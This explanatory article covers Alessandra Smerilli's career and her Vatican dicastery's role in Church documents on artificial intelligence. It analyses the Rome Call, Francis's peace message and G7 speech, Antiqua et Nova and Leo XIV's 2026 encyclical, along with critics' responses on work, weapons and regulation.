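# Alessandra Smerilli, the Vatican's Development Office and the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence

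## Who Smerilli is and what her office does

Sister Alessandra Smerilli is an Italian economist and a member of the Daughters of Mary Help of Christians, better known as the Salesian Sisters. Since 1 September 2026 she has been prefect, or head, of the Dicastery for Promoting Integral Human Development. A dicastery is a department of the Roman Curia, the offices through which the pope governs the Catholic Church. Hers deals with social justice, migration, health, humanitarian aid and ecology. In May 2026 Pope Leo XIV approved a commission to coordinate the Vatican's work on artificial intelligence and put the dicastery in charge of it for the first year.

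An economist therefore heads the office in charge of that coordination. According to the dicastery's notice *Pope Leo XIV* (2026), Smerilli has entrusted the coordination itself to her predecessor, Cardinal Michael Czerny. Most of the dicastery's record on AI dates from years when Czerny or an earlier prefect was in charge and Smerilli was second in rank or lower. How much of that record is hers depends on what the dicastery is authorized to do and which post she held at the time.

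### The dicastery

Pope Francis created the dicastery by a decree of 17 August 2016, *Humanam progressionem*, which took effect on 1 January 2017 (Francis, 2016). The decree merged four older bodies into it: the Pontifical Council for Justice and Peace, the charity council Cor Unum, and the councils for migrants and for health care workers. It also made the new office especially responsible for migrants, the sick, prisoners, the unemployed, and victims of war, natural disaster, slavery and torture.

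Its present remit comes from *Praedicate Evangelium*, the constitution that Francis gave the Roman Curia in 2022. The relevant articles, which the dicastery reprints in its *Regulatory Framework*, list the economy and work first, then the care of creation, migration and humanitarian emergencies. They also cover conflict prevention, human trafficking, the death penalty, corruption, financial speculation, medical supplies for poor countries and the pastoral care of seafarers and airport staff. They do not mention artificial intelligence or digital technology. The dicastery addresses AI through subjects that are on the list, such as lost jobs, the conduct of war or unequal trade between rich and poor countries.

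These articles describe the dicastery's work with mild verbs such as "promotes", "supports", "examines", "encourages" and "cooperates". It studies and spreads the Church's social doctrine, and it helps local churches and bishops' conferences (the national assemblies of bishops). No article lets it impose obligations on governments or companies, but it has firmer authority in a few areas of Church life. It directs the Apostolate of the Sea, which looks after sailors, and supervises international Catholic charitable associations and funds.

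Article 172 requires the dicastery to keep in close touch with the Secretariat of State, the pope's diplomatic and administrative office, on matters involving relations with governments, "especially when it intends to speak publicly". Delegations to intergovernmental meetings represent the Holy See, the Catholic Church's central government, which also takes part in international diplomacy. The dicastery helps to staff these delegations and supplies them with material. Rome Reports' *Vatican's social dicastery presents its work program* gives an example from migration, where the office's work allowed the Holy See to contribute to a United Nations compact. The dicastery could help the Holy See present a position on AI at the United Nations in the same way. It can advise, bring people together and support local churches, but it cannot make rules that bind software firms.

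Her office has three sections. Listening and Dialogue hears from bishops, and from those who work with them, about what is holding their people back. Research and Reflection studies the problems they raise and suggests pastoral guidelines. Communication and Restitution takes the results back to the local churches and shares them more widely. Czerny explained the word "restitution" in Catholic News Agency's *Everything is connected*, saying that poor people have often told others their troubles, received sympathy and heard nothing more, and that "we owe them an answer". Smerilli, then secretary, told Rome Reports that material has to keep moving through all three stages so that it does not remain "just words".

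This method suits problems that a diocese can see for itself, such as a flooded district or a mine that poisons a river. It suits AI less well, because a bishop may hear that a call centre has closed without learning much about the system that replaced it. *Praedicate Evangelium* directs the dicastery to use experts from religious orders and from development and aid organisations, so it has to find engineers elsewhere.

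### Integral human development and the common good

The dicastery takes its standards from Catholic social teaching, the body of Church doctrine on economic, political and social life. Writers usually date this teaching from *Rerum Novarum*, an encyclical that Pope Leo XIII published in 1891. An encyclical is a letter of high teaching authority from the pope to the Church and often to everyone.

The phrase "integral human development" in the dicastery's name comes from a later encyclical, Paul VI's *Populorum Progressio* of 1967. It means the development of every person and of the whole person, which includes health, family, community, culture and spiritual life as well as income. The dicastery's *Mission* therefore says that "narrow monetary indices or technology alone" cannot measure progress, and it counts future generations among those whose development matters. In National Catholic Register's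 *Everything is Connected*, Czerny added that if others go without so that one person can prosper, something is wrong with the prosperity itself.

The common good is the set of social conditions that let all persons and groups flourish. It differs from a sum of private gains. Suppose a change brings 900 people €10 each and costs ten people €500 each. The gains of €9,000 exceed the losses of €5,000, so the change is an improvement if only the total matters. Judging whether it serves the common good also means asking whether those ten people still have what they need for a decent life.

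A warehouse might introduce software that sets every worker's route and pace. If parcels per hour and profit both rise, the software has succeeded by those measures. Judging it by integral human development also means considering how the new pace affects the workers' health, whether they still make any decisions during a shift, and what has happened to the people the firm no longer needs. Judging it by the common good means considering the town around the warehouse and who shares in the savings. The firm might satisfy both standards by keeping the software, slowing the pace and retraining the people it displaced, though output would fall somewhat.

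Several related principles guide such answers. Solidarity is the commitment of people to one another's welfare, especially that of the weakest. Subsidiarity holds that a larger body should help smaller ones act without taking over what they can do themselves, which in the warehouse would favour giving the workers a say in how the software runs. The universal destination of goods is the doctrine that the goods of the earth are meant for everyone, so ownership carries duties. These principles do not specify how much output a manager should give up for how much relief, so two people who accept all of them can still disagree about the warehouse.

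### From economist to prefect

Smerilli's research concerns a related problem, why people cooperate when it is against their self-interest. She holds doctorates from La Sapienza in Rome and from the University of East Anglia in England, where her supervisor was Robert Sugden, an economist known for his work on cooperation. *New Perspectives on Cooperation and Team Reasoning* (Smerilli, 2014) starts from the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which two players each choose whether to cooperate or defect. Suppose each gets 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, while a lone defector gets 4 and the other player gets nothing. A player who asks "What should I do?" will defect, since she gets more by defecting whatever the other does. Two such players end up with 1 each. A player who asks "What should we do?" looks for the best pair of choices, finds that joint cooperation yields the most, and does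 her part in it. Economists call this team reasoning.

The thesis reports limits to team reasoning. In an experiment that Smerilli ran with Sugden and Marco Faillo, the theory mispredicted people's choices when its solution was worse for the players than another available one and did not make up for this with greater equality. Another chapter, written with the economist Luigino Bruni, models a population that plays the dilemma repeatedly. In the model, people who cooperate unconditionally, whom much of the literature calls suckers, can start cooperation where almost nobody cooperates, but too many of them do harm. This work is game theory, and no Church doctrine follows from it, but it shows that Smerilli takes "we" seriously as a unit of decision, which is close to what the common good requires of a society. Economy of Communion (2026), a network that promotes an economy of giving and reciprocity,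 praises her for this line of work and names her as a co-founder of the School of Civil Economy, one of its related ventures.

Smerilli began to coordinate the economics task force of the Vatican's Covid-19 commission in April 2020, according to the dicastery's *Superiors*. She joined the dicastery's leadership on 24 March 2021 as undersecretary for faith and development. That summer, Cardinal Blase Cupich of Chicago evaluated the dicastery at Francis's request, with the help of Helen Alford, the vice rector of the Pontifical University of St. Thomas, and Pier Francesco Pinelli, a management consultant. On 26 August, Francis made Smerilli interim secretary, replacing two departing officials, and appointed her to lead the Covid commission with the prefect, Cardinal Peter Turkson, and the migration specialist Fabio Baggio. America (2021), a Jesuit magazine, reported that the interim post made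 her the highest-ranking woman in the Roman Curia, and that it was not publicly known whether the changes resulted from Cupich's report.

On 23 April 2022, Francis made Smerilli full secretary and Czerny prefect. According to UISG's *Appointment of the Prefect, Secretary, Under-Secretary*, the announcement charged the new leadership with carrying out the evaluation's recommendations. A secretary is the second-ranking official of a dicastery and runs its daily work. In the dicastery's *Sister Alessandra Smerilli is the new Prefect of the Dicastery* (2026), Czerny compared her role to that of a chief executive and credited her with helping to rethink and reorganise the whole structure.

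Turkson, a Ghanaian, had been prefect from the start. Czerny, a Czech-born Canadian Jesuit, took over provisionally at the beginning of 2022, as Catholic News Agency's *Pope Francis names Cardinal Czerny head of the Dicastery* (2022) records, and stayed until he retired at 80. Set beside Smerilli's own posts, the succession looks like this:

| Period | Prefect | Smerilli's post |
|---|---|---|
| January 2017 to March 2020 | Turkson | none in the dicastery |
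| April 2020 to March 2021 | Turkson | coordinator, Covid commission's economics task force |
| March to August 2021 | Turkson | undersecretary |
| August to December 2021 | Turkson | interim secretary |
| January to April 2022 | Czerny (interim) | interim secretary |
| April 2022 to August 2026 | Czerny | secretary |
| Since 1 September 2026 | Smerilli | prefect |

Leo's encyclical on AI and the founding of the AI commission both date from May 2026, three months before the period in the last row begins. After five years running the office's daily work, Smerilli has surely shaped some of what it produced. But crediting her with a particular text requires her signature, a speech or a statement under her name.

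### A prefect and a pro-prefect

When Leo appointed Smerilli prefect on 30 June 2026, he also made Baggio, a cardinal since December 2024, pro-prefect "with special responsibility for the Laudato Si' Higher Education Center", according to the Holy See Press Office's bulletin *Resignations and Appointments* (2026). The centre takes its name from Francis's 2015 encyclical on ecology. Monsignor Jozef Barlaš, a Slovak canon lawyer, became secretary. The bulletin did not explain how the prefect and the pro-prefect would divide their authority, and a week later The Pillar's *What does Leo think about lay governance?* (2026) noted that the Holy See had not explained the arrangement at all.

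The one precedent came in January 2025, when Francis made another religious sister, Simona Brambilla, prefect of the Vatican department for religious orders, with Cardinal Ángel Fernández Artime as pro-prefect. That pairing reflects an old dispute about whether someone who is not ordained can govern in the Church. *Praedicate Evangelium* allows "any member of the faithful" to head a dicastery, depending on the powers that the particular office needs. Cardinal Gianfranco Ghirlanda, a canon lawyer close to Francis, argued that authority to govern comes from the pope's commission and does not need ordination. Cardinal Marc Ouellet, then head of the Vatican's department for bishops, called this "a Copernican revolution", but The Pillar reports that he moved some way towards Francis's view in 2026.

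The usual explanation for having a pro-prefect follows from this dispute. The Catholic Herald's *Leo names religious sister to lead Vatican dicastery* (2026) reports that the cardinal is there to sign documents that require a cleric, and calls the result "somewhat farcical". This explanation makes sense for Brambilla's department, which can merge or suppress religious institutes, but fits Smerilli's poorly because such documents are rarer there, as the Herald concedes. The Pillar finds the choice puzzling for the same reason and notes that Leo had just named a laywoman, María Montserrat Alvarado, to head the communications department without a pro-prefect.

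Commentators also disagree about who outranks whom. The Herald described the cardinal in the 2025 pairing as the sister's subordinate. Catholic World Report's *The cardinal in DC, the sister in Rome* (2025) held that a pro-prefect has the same authority in Church law as a prefect, so the department has two heads on paper. A separate analysis in Catholic World Report also rejected the idea of a cardinal who is merely second in rank, and noted that nobody had said how the balance of power would work. These are interpretations of the Brambilla case, and Smerilli's may turn out differently in practice.

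The uncertainty probably matters little for AI. A statement on automation and wages does not obviously need an ordained signatory, and the only task Leo has publicly assigned to Baggio is the ecology centre. But no published rule determines whose view would prevail if the prefect and pro-prefect disagreed about such a statement.

Avelino Chico, an Angolan Jesuit who studies migration, and Claudia Leal Luna, a Chilean moral theologian, joined them as undersecretaries on 5 November 2026. With Smerilli, Baggio and Barlaš, they make up the dicastery's leadership. None of the five official biographies lists training in computing.

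## Four Vatican texts on AI, 2020 to 2025, and the dicastery's part in each

Pope Francis and several Vatican offices issued four main texts on AI between 2020 and 2025. The Dicastery for Promoting Integral Human Development has a documented part in one of them, the pope's peace message for 2024, which it announced, presented and supplied with study material. Smerilli's known part in that work is a short statement in a video. The official texts of the other three name nobody from the dicastery, and its page on artificial intelligence lists the peace message and five items from 2026 but not these three. The dicastery could still have given informal advice on them.

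### The Rome Call for AI Ethics

The Pontifical Academy for Life, the Vatican's body for bioethics, launched the Rome Call on 28 February 2020, before Smerilli worked for the dicastery. Rome Call's *The Call for AI Ethics was signed in Rome* (2022) names the first signatories: Archbishop Vincenzo Paglia, then the academy's president; Brad Smith, president of Microsoft; John Kelly III, an executive vice president of IBM; Qu Dongyu, head of the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization; and Paola Pisano for the Italian government. In *Chiesa cattolica e intelligenza artificiale*, the canon lawyer Santoro (2025) credits the Call to the Holy See, which fairly describes the Vatican's position but does not specify which office did the work.

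Signatories of the Pontifical Academy for Life's *Rome Call for AI Ethics* (2020) undertake to promote "algor-ethics", which means building ethical principles into an algorithm from the start of its design. The document sets out six principles. Transparency means that AI systems must in principle be explainable. Inclusion means taking everyone's needs into account so that all can benefit. Responsibility applies to the people who design and deploy AI. Impartiality rules out creating or acting on bias. The fifth principle is that AI systems must be able to work reliably, and the sixth is that they must work securely and respect users' privacy.

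The surrounding text is sometimes more specific than the principles. It proposes a "duty of explanation", under which people could learn the logic and purpose of an algorithm that makes decisions. The sponsors also want people to know when they are dealing with a machine, and they want new regulation for technologies that pose a higher risk to human rights, such as facial recognition. They do not mention weapons, and they say little about jobs beyond hoping that technology will support people and not gradually replace them.

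The Call has grown mainly by adding religions and technology companies. Francis set up the RenAIssance Foundation in April 2021 to spread it, according to the Holy See Press Office (2024). Representatives of Judaism, Christianity and Islam signed in 2023, and 16 religious leaders, including Buddhists, Hindus, Zoroastrians and Bahá'ís, signed in Hiroshima in July 2024. The network equipment maker Cisco also signed in 2024. The chip designer Qualcomm followed in June 2025 and the business software firm Salesforce that October, according to the Rome Call (2025). Smaller organisations were still joining in January 2026.

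Critics objected within days of the launch that the pledge was not binding. Fortune (2020) expected complaints that the principles were vague and lacked enforcement, and noted that Google, Facebook and Amazon had not signed. The Next Web's *Vatican's AI ethics plan lacks the legal restrictions it needs* (2020) observed that the six values were already common in corporate ethics programmes, including Microsoft's. It also raised the charge of "ethics washing", in which a company adopts ethical principles to deflect criticism and ward off regulation. It called for independent oversight, practical mechanisms and openness about how companies reach their decisions.

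The sponsors have given several replies. Paglia called the first signing a starting point and said that joining carries real costs for companies in how they develop and distribute their products. In an interview reproduced in Creatori di Futuro's *La fabbrica (AI) di San Pietro*, Paolo Benanti, the ethicist who leads the RenAIssance Foundation, said that the Call takes no money from signatories because that would be a conflict of interest, and that it will have done its job when nobody needs it. Renzo Pegoraro, Paglia's successor, said in 2025 that the point was to turn principles into practice. These are decent answers to the suspicion that companies are buying moral approval, but they do not address the complaint that nobody checks whether signatories keep their commitments.

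The terms of membership do not settle that complaint either. In *Join Us*, the Rome Call's organisers say they want organisations whose past conduct is compatible with the principles, and they require signatories to make concrete commitments and report what they have done. The terms set no deadline for a report and mention no auditor or penalty.

No comparable scorecard for the Rome Call has appeared, but there is one for eight voluntary commitments that 16 companies made to the US government from 2023 onwards. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025), Wang, Huang and colleagues split the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators and looked for evidence in what the companies had published by the end of 2024. The average score was 53%. Microsoft scored 73.3%, IBM 53.3% and Salesforce, which had not yet joined the Rome Call, 50%.

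A missing point means that the researchers found no adequate public evidence, so a company may have kept the promise without publicising it. The result is still bad news for the Rome Call, because outsiders could not tell whether companies had kept promises that were fairly detailed in places, such as offering rewards to people who report security flaws. Wang and colleagues recommend that pledges state exactly what would count as fulfilment and let the public verify it. A principle such as "AI systems must be able to work reliably" does not meet the first recommendation.

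### The peace message for 2024

Francis seems to have shared some of the critics' doubts. In *Artificial Intelligence and Peace* (Francis, 2023), his message for the World Day of Peace on 1 January 2024, he wrote that it is not enough to presume that designers will act ethically. He wanted new or stronger bodies to examine ethical problems and protect the people AI affects. He also urged governments to adopt a binding international treaty on the development and use of AI. He asked that the poor and others who usually go unheard have a voice in debates about regulation.

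Francis wrote that industrial uses of AI were rapidly taking over jobs once done only by people. He saw a serious risk that a few people would benefit disproportionately while many others became poorer, and asked the international community to make job security and just wages a high priority. He also linked inequality to automated decisions, writing that software might soon determine who gets a mortgage, a job, asylum or social assistance, and that systematic errors in it can multiply individual injustices into a wider social one.

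His demand on weapons was comparatively modest. He argued that an autonomous weapon can never be a morally responsible subject, because moral judgment is more than a set of algorithms, so people must keep "adequate, meaningful and consistent human oversight" of weapon systems. He called research on lethal autonomous weapons a cause for grave concern but did not ask for a ban. He also worried that controlling weapons from a distance weakens operators' sense of the destruction and of their own responsibility for it.

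The dicastery was involved by 8 August 2023, when a communiqué from the Dicastery for Promoting Integral Human Development (2023) announced the theme. In January 2023 Francis had told a Rome Call meeting, in a speech published by the Holy See (2023), that people must be vigilant and work to stop the discriminatory use of AI tools from taking root at the expense of the weakest and the excluded. The communiqué's central sentence repeats this in nearly the same words but mentions violence as well as discrimination. So at this stage the dicastery was passing on the pope's language, some of which he had first addressed to another Vatican body's project.

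Czerny, then prefect, presented the finished message to the press on 14 December with three academics: Mathieu Guillermin, Riccardo Lufrani and the computer scientist Barbara Caputo. Campisi (2023) reports in *Cardinal Czerny* that the dicastery also offered videos, information and theological reflections in five languages. None of this shows who drafted the message. Francis alone signed it, and Czerny explained it throughout as Francis's text.

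Czerny did not always explain Francis's message neutrally. In *The 2024 Peace Message* (Czerny, 2023), he said that "knowledge machines" and robotics were "wiping out more and more jobs, with major increases in poverty". Francis had written of a risk of impoverishment, but Czerny described the poverty as already happening and gave no figures. He also said that war is the use of AI "we" fear most, because in the end only an algorithm pulls the trigger. Both claims are Czerny's and should not be credited to the pope or Smerilli.

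The Dicastery for Promoting Integral Human Development's *World Day of Peace 2024* (2024) quotes Smerilli, the dicastery's secretary, from the video about the message. She said that "the Church cannot not be interested in artificial intelligence", since technology affects people and the Church should take part in the discussion. Christian Barone, a theologian at the dicastery, saw uses for AI in education and crop monitoring, and warned that the way these systems collect data can worsen racial and cultural discrimination. In the quoted remark, Smerilli gives a reason for a Vatican office to talk about AI, but no view on the treaty, weapons or wages.

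### Francis at the G7

Six months later, on 14 June 2024, Francis spoke about AI to the G7 leaders in southern Italy. The Vatican published the full version of his speech as *Uno strumento affascinante e tremendo* (Francesco, 2024), "a fascinating and fearsome tool". The speech cites the peace message repeatedly, so the dicastery's connection to it is indirect at most. There is better evidence for Benanti's influence. *The Pope's AI guru on the human impact of tech*, a page by the consultancy Roland Berger, compares his statements with the pope's and concludes that some of his ideas found their way into the speech. The resemblance is plausible evidence of influence, but it does not establish who wrote which lines.

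The speech centres on a distinction between choosing and deciding. A machine can choose, meaning that it picks one of several options by applying fixed criteria or statistical inference. A human being can also decide, which takes a practical judgment about what matters and what one owes to others. Francis links this to *phronesis*, the Greek philosophers' word for practical wisdom. He concludes that people must keep meaningful control over what AI programs choose, or they will come to depend on machines for decisions about their own lives.

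Francis's main example is software that helps judges decide whether a prisoner may serve the rest of a sentence at home. The program estimates how likely the prisoner is to reoffend from the type of crime, conduct in prison and psychological assessments. It may also have access to the prisoner's ethnic origin, education and credit. A person's ethnic group, or even an old unpaid parking fine, can then affect the outcome. Francis objects that these categories contain prejudices, and that a human being can change in ways the machine cannot take into account.

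Judges also sort people into categories, often without noticing, and a well-tested program might make fewer mistakes than they do. Francis's point about prejudice is vulnerable to this objection, since one could measure the bias of both and choose whichever is less biased. His point about deciding is less vulnerable because it concerns who answers for a prisoner's fate, and a program cannot answer for anything, however few errors it makes. The harder problem is a judge who approves whatever the program recommends. Francis recognises that such tools can in practice give a machine the last word, but he does not explain how a court would prevent this.

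Francis said in the speech that generative AI develops no new concepts or analyses and only repackages what it finds. This is no longer true of the strongest systems, but his distinction between choice and decision does not depend on that claim.

He went further on weapons than he had in December. He asked governments to rethink the development and use of lethal autonomous weapons in order to ban their use, starting with a commitment to stronger human control. He said no machine should ever choose to kill a human being. A weapon that selects and strikes human targets by itself plainly breaks this rule, but it is less clear how far software may narrow a list of targets before an officer approves one.

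Francis then praised the Rome Call as a set of principles that different cultures and companies could share even without agreeing on all their values. In the last part of the speech, he argued that individuals have to use AI well, but that politics has to create the conditions in which they can. He did not repeat his call for a treaty, although his audience included several of the governments whose support it would need.

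### *Antiqua et Nova*

Two Vatican departments, one responsible for doctrine and the other for culture and education, published *Antiqua et Nova*, the longest of the four texts at 117 numbered paragraphs, on 28 January 2025. The prefect and one secretary of each office signed it, and Francis approved it. Nobody signed for Smerilli's dicastery. The note uses the phrase "integral human development", which is common Vatican vocabulary, and often quotes the 2024 peace message, but neither shows who took part in the drafting. The note is addressed first to parents, teachers, pastors and bishops, and then to anyone who thinks technology should serve the common good (5).

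Its argument begins with the word "intelligence". Researchers usually call a machine intelligent if it produces suitable answers, however it arrives at them (10–11). In the Turing test, for example, a machine passes if a person cannot tell its behaviour from a human being's. In the Christian account, human intelligence belongs to the whole person. It includes step-by-step reasoning and the direct grasp of a truth (14). It also depends on having a body and living with other people (16–18), and it is open to moral and religious questions (29). The two offices therefore regard AI as a product of human intelligence rather than an artificial form of it (35).

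Someone who defines intelligence by function will not find this persuasive, and would ask what difference was left if a machine matched every human performance. The two offices reply in a footnote that even a general AI which appeared truly intelligent would "remain functional in nature". No advance in the technology could disprove this view, but no test could confirm it either. Their claim in paragraph 32 that AI cannot "currently" replicate moral discernment is more open to disproof.

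According to paragraph 34, if intelligence is only the performance of tasks, people may start to value one another by the tasks they can perform. An unconscious patient or a frail old person would then count for less. In Catholic teaching, a person's dignity does not vary with ability, and the later paragraphs on work rely on this principle.

The two offices write that AI may raise productivity and create jobs (66), but that it often makes workers adapt to the speed of machines (67). It can also strip them of skills, subject them to automated surveillance and confine them to repetitive tasks. Paragraph 68 raises the possibility that human labour might eventually lose its economic value altogether. Paragraph 70 says that AI should assist human judgment, not replace it, and that technological progress should not aim to replace more and more human work. The note does not explain how to decide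 when the gain from automating a dangerous or miserable job would justify losing that job.

The passages on the economy are more specific about who might gain. If a few corporations control AI applications, they may keep the value that AI creates, leaving little for the businesses that use it (64). Handing finance and the economy over to digital systems could also weaken local institutions, where people still settle problems by talking to one another (65). Paragraph 53 treats the same concentration as a political danger because a few powerful companies could manipulate opinion for profit. The size of the datasets also makes it hard to hold any one person accountable. The two offices want regulation to keep every legal entity accountable for its use of AI (46), but they do not propose breaking up large firms or putting AI under public ownership.

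Paragraphs 98 to 103 deal with war. Autonomous weapons make war easier to wage, which conflicts with the principle that force must be a last resort, and they could set off an arms race (99). The note repeats Francis's call to ban their use (100). It also says the fear of AI as an "existential risk", a threat to the survival of whole regions or of humanity, deserves serious attention (101), though the two offices consider malicious human users the more immediate danger (102). They ask for the highest ethical scrutiny of other military uses (103), so an army could still use AI to plan supplies or detect incoming missiles.

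### A hiring system under each text

Suppose a firm receives 1,000 job applications, and its software rejects 900 of them before a recruiter reads the rest. Under the Rome Call, the firm should tell applicants that a machine sorted them, be able to explain the criteria, guard against bias and protect applicants' data. If the firm did all this, it could still let the software's 900 rejections stand.

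The peace message would require more of governments. Francis lists suitability for a job among the judgments AI may come to make, and he wants people to check whether such technology respects human dignity and fraternity before anyone uses it. Some outside body would have to protect the applicants because the firm's good intentions would not be enough, particularly if many employers bought the same software and a single flaw made them all reject the same people.

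The prisoner example Francis gave at the G7 applies fairly well to hiring, though he did not discuss hiring there. The software made a choice about 900 people, and no human decided anything. To correct that, a recruiter would need the time and authority to overturn rejections. At five minutes a file, reading all 900 would take 75 hours, which may be most of the time the software saved. Francis did not say whether checking a sample would be enough.

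*Antiqua et Nova* points towards the same human review, because it says AI should assist judgment (70). It adds that someone must be accountable at each stage of the process (44), so the developer and the employer could not simply blame each other. The firm should also not use a person's past behaviour to deny them the chance to change (94), which would count against software that rejects anyone with an old conviction.

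None of the four texts would forbid the software outright. A rejected applicant who suspected bias could not rely on any of them in court, and would need the protective bodies and binding law that Francis asked for in the peace message.

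## The 2026 encyclical and the Vatican's AI commission

Pope Leo XIV's first encyclical, *Magnifica Humanitas* (Leo XIV, 2026), is about AI. An encyclical has more teaching authority than any of the four earlier texts. Leo signed it on 15 May 2026, 135 years to the day after *Rerum Novarum*, and published it on 25 May. The Vatican announced the AI commission on 16 May. Czerny, who was still prefect, presented the encyclical and signed the act that set up the commission.

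### The argument of *Magnifica Humanitas*

Leo begins with two building projects from the Bible (7–8). The builders of the Tower of Babel want a single language, a single technology and power for themselves, and are scattered. Nehemiah, who rebuilds the walls of Jerusalem after the exile, gives each family a section and listens to its concerns. Leo thinks AI risks ending up like Babel. Private companies, many of them transnational, now direct innovation with more resources than many governments have (5), while most people watch from a distance and hope for the best (6).

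Leo blames this partly on what Francis called the technocratic paradigm, the habit of treating efficiency and control as the measure of everything. He argues that AI strengthens this habit, so that people come to see themselves as projects to optimise (112). Some lives then look less useful, and it becomes easier to justify sacrifices that fall on the weakest (117). He accepts that it is right to relieve suffering (118) and that technology can support care (114), so his argument does not rule out hearing aids. It is harder to say what he would think of a drug that improves a healthy person's memory. He contrasts technology that serves human relationships with technology that promises a purely technical "salvation" (117), and many uses fall between the two.

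The paragraphs on governance (102–109) start from automated decisions about jobs, credit, public services and people's reputations. Leo denies that the software is morally neutral, because what every tool measures, ignores and optimises reflects priorities (104). A system that excludes people without appeal is already wrong in its design, however carefully its owner uses it. He wants clear responsibility at every stage, including someone who can justify a decision and repair the harm it does (105). The firm whose software rejected 900 applicants would therefore owe them a way to appeal to someone who can reverse the result, as well as the explanation that the Rome Call asks for.

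Leo argues that ethics "in the abstract" is not enough, and also asks for robust law, independent oversight and, at times, slower adoption of AI (106). He wants data ownership regulated because many people contribute to data, and suggests managing it as a common or shared good (108). For example, a region's hospitals might put their scans in a public trust that sets the terms on which companies can train diagnostic software. This example is not Leo's, and he does not say how contributors would take part in running such a scheme.

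Leo also discusses alignment, the effort to make AI systems act according to human values (107). He worries that alignment could succeed and still leave a few companies to choose the values. He wants people to be able to debate the ethical frameworks openly and test them against shared standards of social justice. A developer could reply that people do not share one standard of social justice, so the company will have to choose in the end. This is a real difficulty, but open debate would at least let people learn which values a system follows and object to them.

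In paragraph 109, Leo writes that solidarity requires recognition of the "hidden, often exploited workers" who sustain algorithmic systems. These include contractors who label images, grade a chatbot's answers or screen violent videos, often for low pay in poorer countries. Recognition alone is a modest demand, since a company could publish the names of its subcontractors without paying them more. Chapter four discusses exploitation further, in a passage on "new forms of slavery".

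### What "disarming" AI means

In paragraph 110, Leo says that AI must be "disarmed", his best-known phrase. He means freeing it from the competitive mentality he sees in business and research as well as in armies, which drives a race for more powerful algorithms and larger datasets. He also means ending monopoly control and rejecting the assumption that technical power gives anyone the right to govern. He says explicitly that disarming AI does not mean rejecting technology.

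In his launch address, *Presentation of the Encyclical Letter "Magnifica Humanitas"* (Leo XIV, 2026), the pope said he had deliberately chosen a strong word to attract attention and awaken consciences. He compared it with the Church's long work for nuclear disarmament. The comparison is loose, because inspectors can count warheads and watch technicians dismantle them but cannot verify a change in mentality, and paragraph 110 does not specify which systems anyone should give up. The practical content has to come from the neighbouring paragraphs on law, oversight, pace and data.

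Leo told the audience that he had heard troubling accounts of increasingly autonomous weapons that are practically beyond human control. Chapter five of the encyclical places AI weapons within a wider argument about the normalisation of war and the weakening of cooperation between states. In a passage that the Dicastery for Promoting Integral Human Development quotes in its notice on the commission, he warns that technology cut off from ethics will make decisions about life and death faster and more impersonal, and will make force look like an immediate and workable option. *Antiqua et Nova* similarly argues that autonomous weapons make war easier to start.

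### Work and unemployment

Stephen Barrows of the Acton Institute, an American think tank that defends economic liberty, summarises the encyclical's paragraphs on employment (148 to 164) in *The Economics of Magnifica Humanitas* (Barrows, 2026). Leo repeats the Church's teaching that work matters for its effect on the worker as well as for what it produces. He treats unemployment as a harm in itself, warns employers against using people as mere instruments, and gives trade unions and other associations an important role. Transformer's *What the Pope got wrong* (2026) reports that his remedies for job losses caused by AI include retraining and new forms of taxation.

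Studies of young workers differ on how much of this has happened so far. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026), at Stanford, found that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the jobs most exposed to AI was 19% below that of their peers, though the title of their paper begins *No Widespread Displacement*. Statistics Canada found no broad evidence that AI had substantially cut hiring, according to Head Topics' *StatCan study finds little evidence AI is driving youth hiring decline* (2026). Hiring of young Canadians also fell in jobs with little exposure to AI, which suggests something else was at least partly responsible.

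The French figures lie between the two. Banque de France's *Generative AI* (2026) reports that permanent hiring of young people has fallen more in exposed occupations since late 2022, with no discernible fall in total headcount. Together, these findings justify concern about how young people get their first jobs more than a forecast of mass unemployment. But they cover only the first few years and would look much the same if larger losses were still to come.

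### Two criticisms

Free-market critics mostly share Leo's aims but dispute his methods. A critique from the Mercatus Center, a market-oriented research centre in Virginia, argues that he "risks confusing moral ends with economic means" on AI and lost jobs, and may recommend policies that defeat his purposes. The Faith & Reason Institute's *Markets, Mercy, and True Prudence* makes the same point while agreeing that the economy exists for people. If a government made it expensive to dismiss workers whom software could replace, those workers would gain, but firms might hire fewer people, and the young would probably suffer most.

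Barrows comes from a similar economic tradition but reads the encyclical more favourably. He points to Leo's statement that economic freedom is necessary and must benefit everyone (158). He thinks AI will inevitably displace some workers, as earlier technologies did, and that everyone has an obligation to help them. He adds that productivity measures do not capture the wisdom and empathy that colleagues bring to an office. His reading is a good answer to anyone who thinks Leo is hostile to markets, but it does not show that a given protection for workers would avoid the side effects that worry the Mercatus critic. That would take evidence about the particular policy.

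Some on the left have the opposite complaint. According to Jacobin's *The Human Soul of the Fight to Control AI* (2026), Leo identifies structural injustices clearly but is less specific about institutions than earlier popes were. In Social Europe's *The Pope Should Have Gone Further on AI*, an economist who believes technological outcomes are matters of choice welcomes the encyclical but, as the title indicates, wanted it to go further.

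The complaint about technical detail comes from Transformer, which says the encyclical sometimes reads like an AI ethics paper from 2022, preoccupied with biased algorithms, water use and control of data. Transformer accepts that these are real problems and that many of Leo's solutions are sensible, but objects that he does not take seriously the possibility of AI that transforms the whole economy. Retraining can help when a few occupations shrink, but is little use if AI companies achieve the scale of automation they hope for.

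Leo XIV in effect replies that this is not the Church's job. "We do not possess technical answers," he said at the launch, adding that the Church does not want to displace the experts. In the encyclical he writes that the consequences of new technologies are "not yet fully predictable" (4), and his paragraphs on alignment and on the race for more powerful systems go beyond the concerns of 2022. But he should still consider how people would live if most of them could no longer earn a wage, which is not an engineering question. He also describes AI as imitating certain human functions, often with greater speed and computing capacity (99). This understates the abilities of the strongest current systems, which also produce original results.

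### The dicastery's part in the encyclical

Czerny and Cardinal Víctor Manuel Fernández, the Vatican's head of doctrine, presented the encyclical in the Synod Hall on 25 May, with Leo in the room. The dicastery's *Artificial intelligence needs to be disarmed* (2026) also lists the theologians Anna Rowlands and Leocadie Lushombo as speakers, along with Christopher Olah, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, but it does not list Smerilli.

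Czerny called the future of AI "a building site", an image that fits Leo's use of Nehemiah. He said that AI's direction "is not written into the technology itself" but depends on human choices, so people must act according to conscience. This seems to conflict with Leo's claim that tools are never morally neutral, unless Czerny was talking about AI's general direction and Leo about particular systems, which reflect their makers' choices once built.

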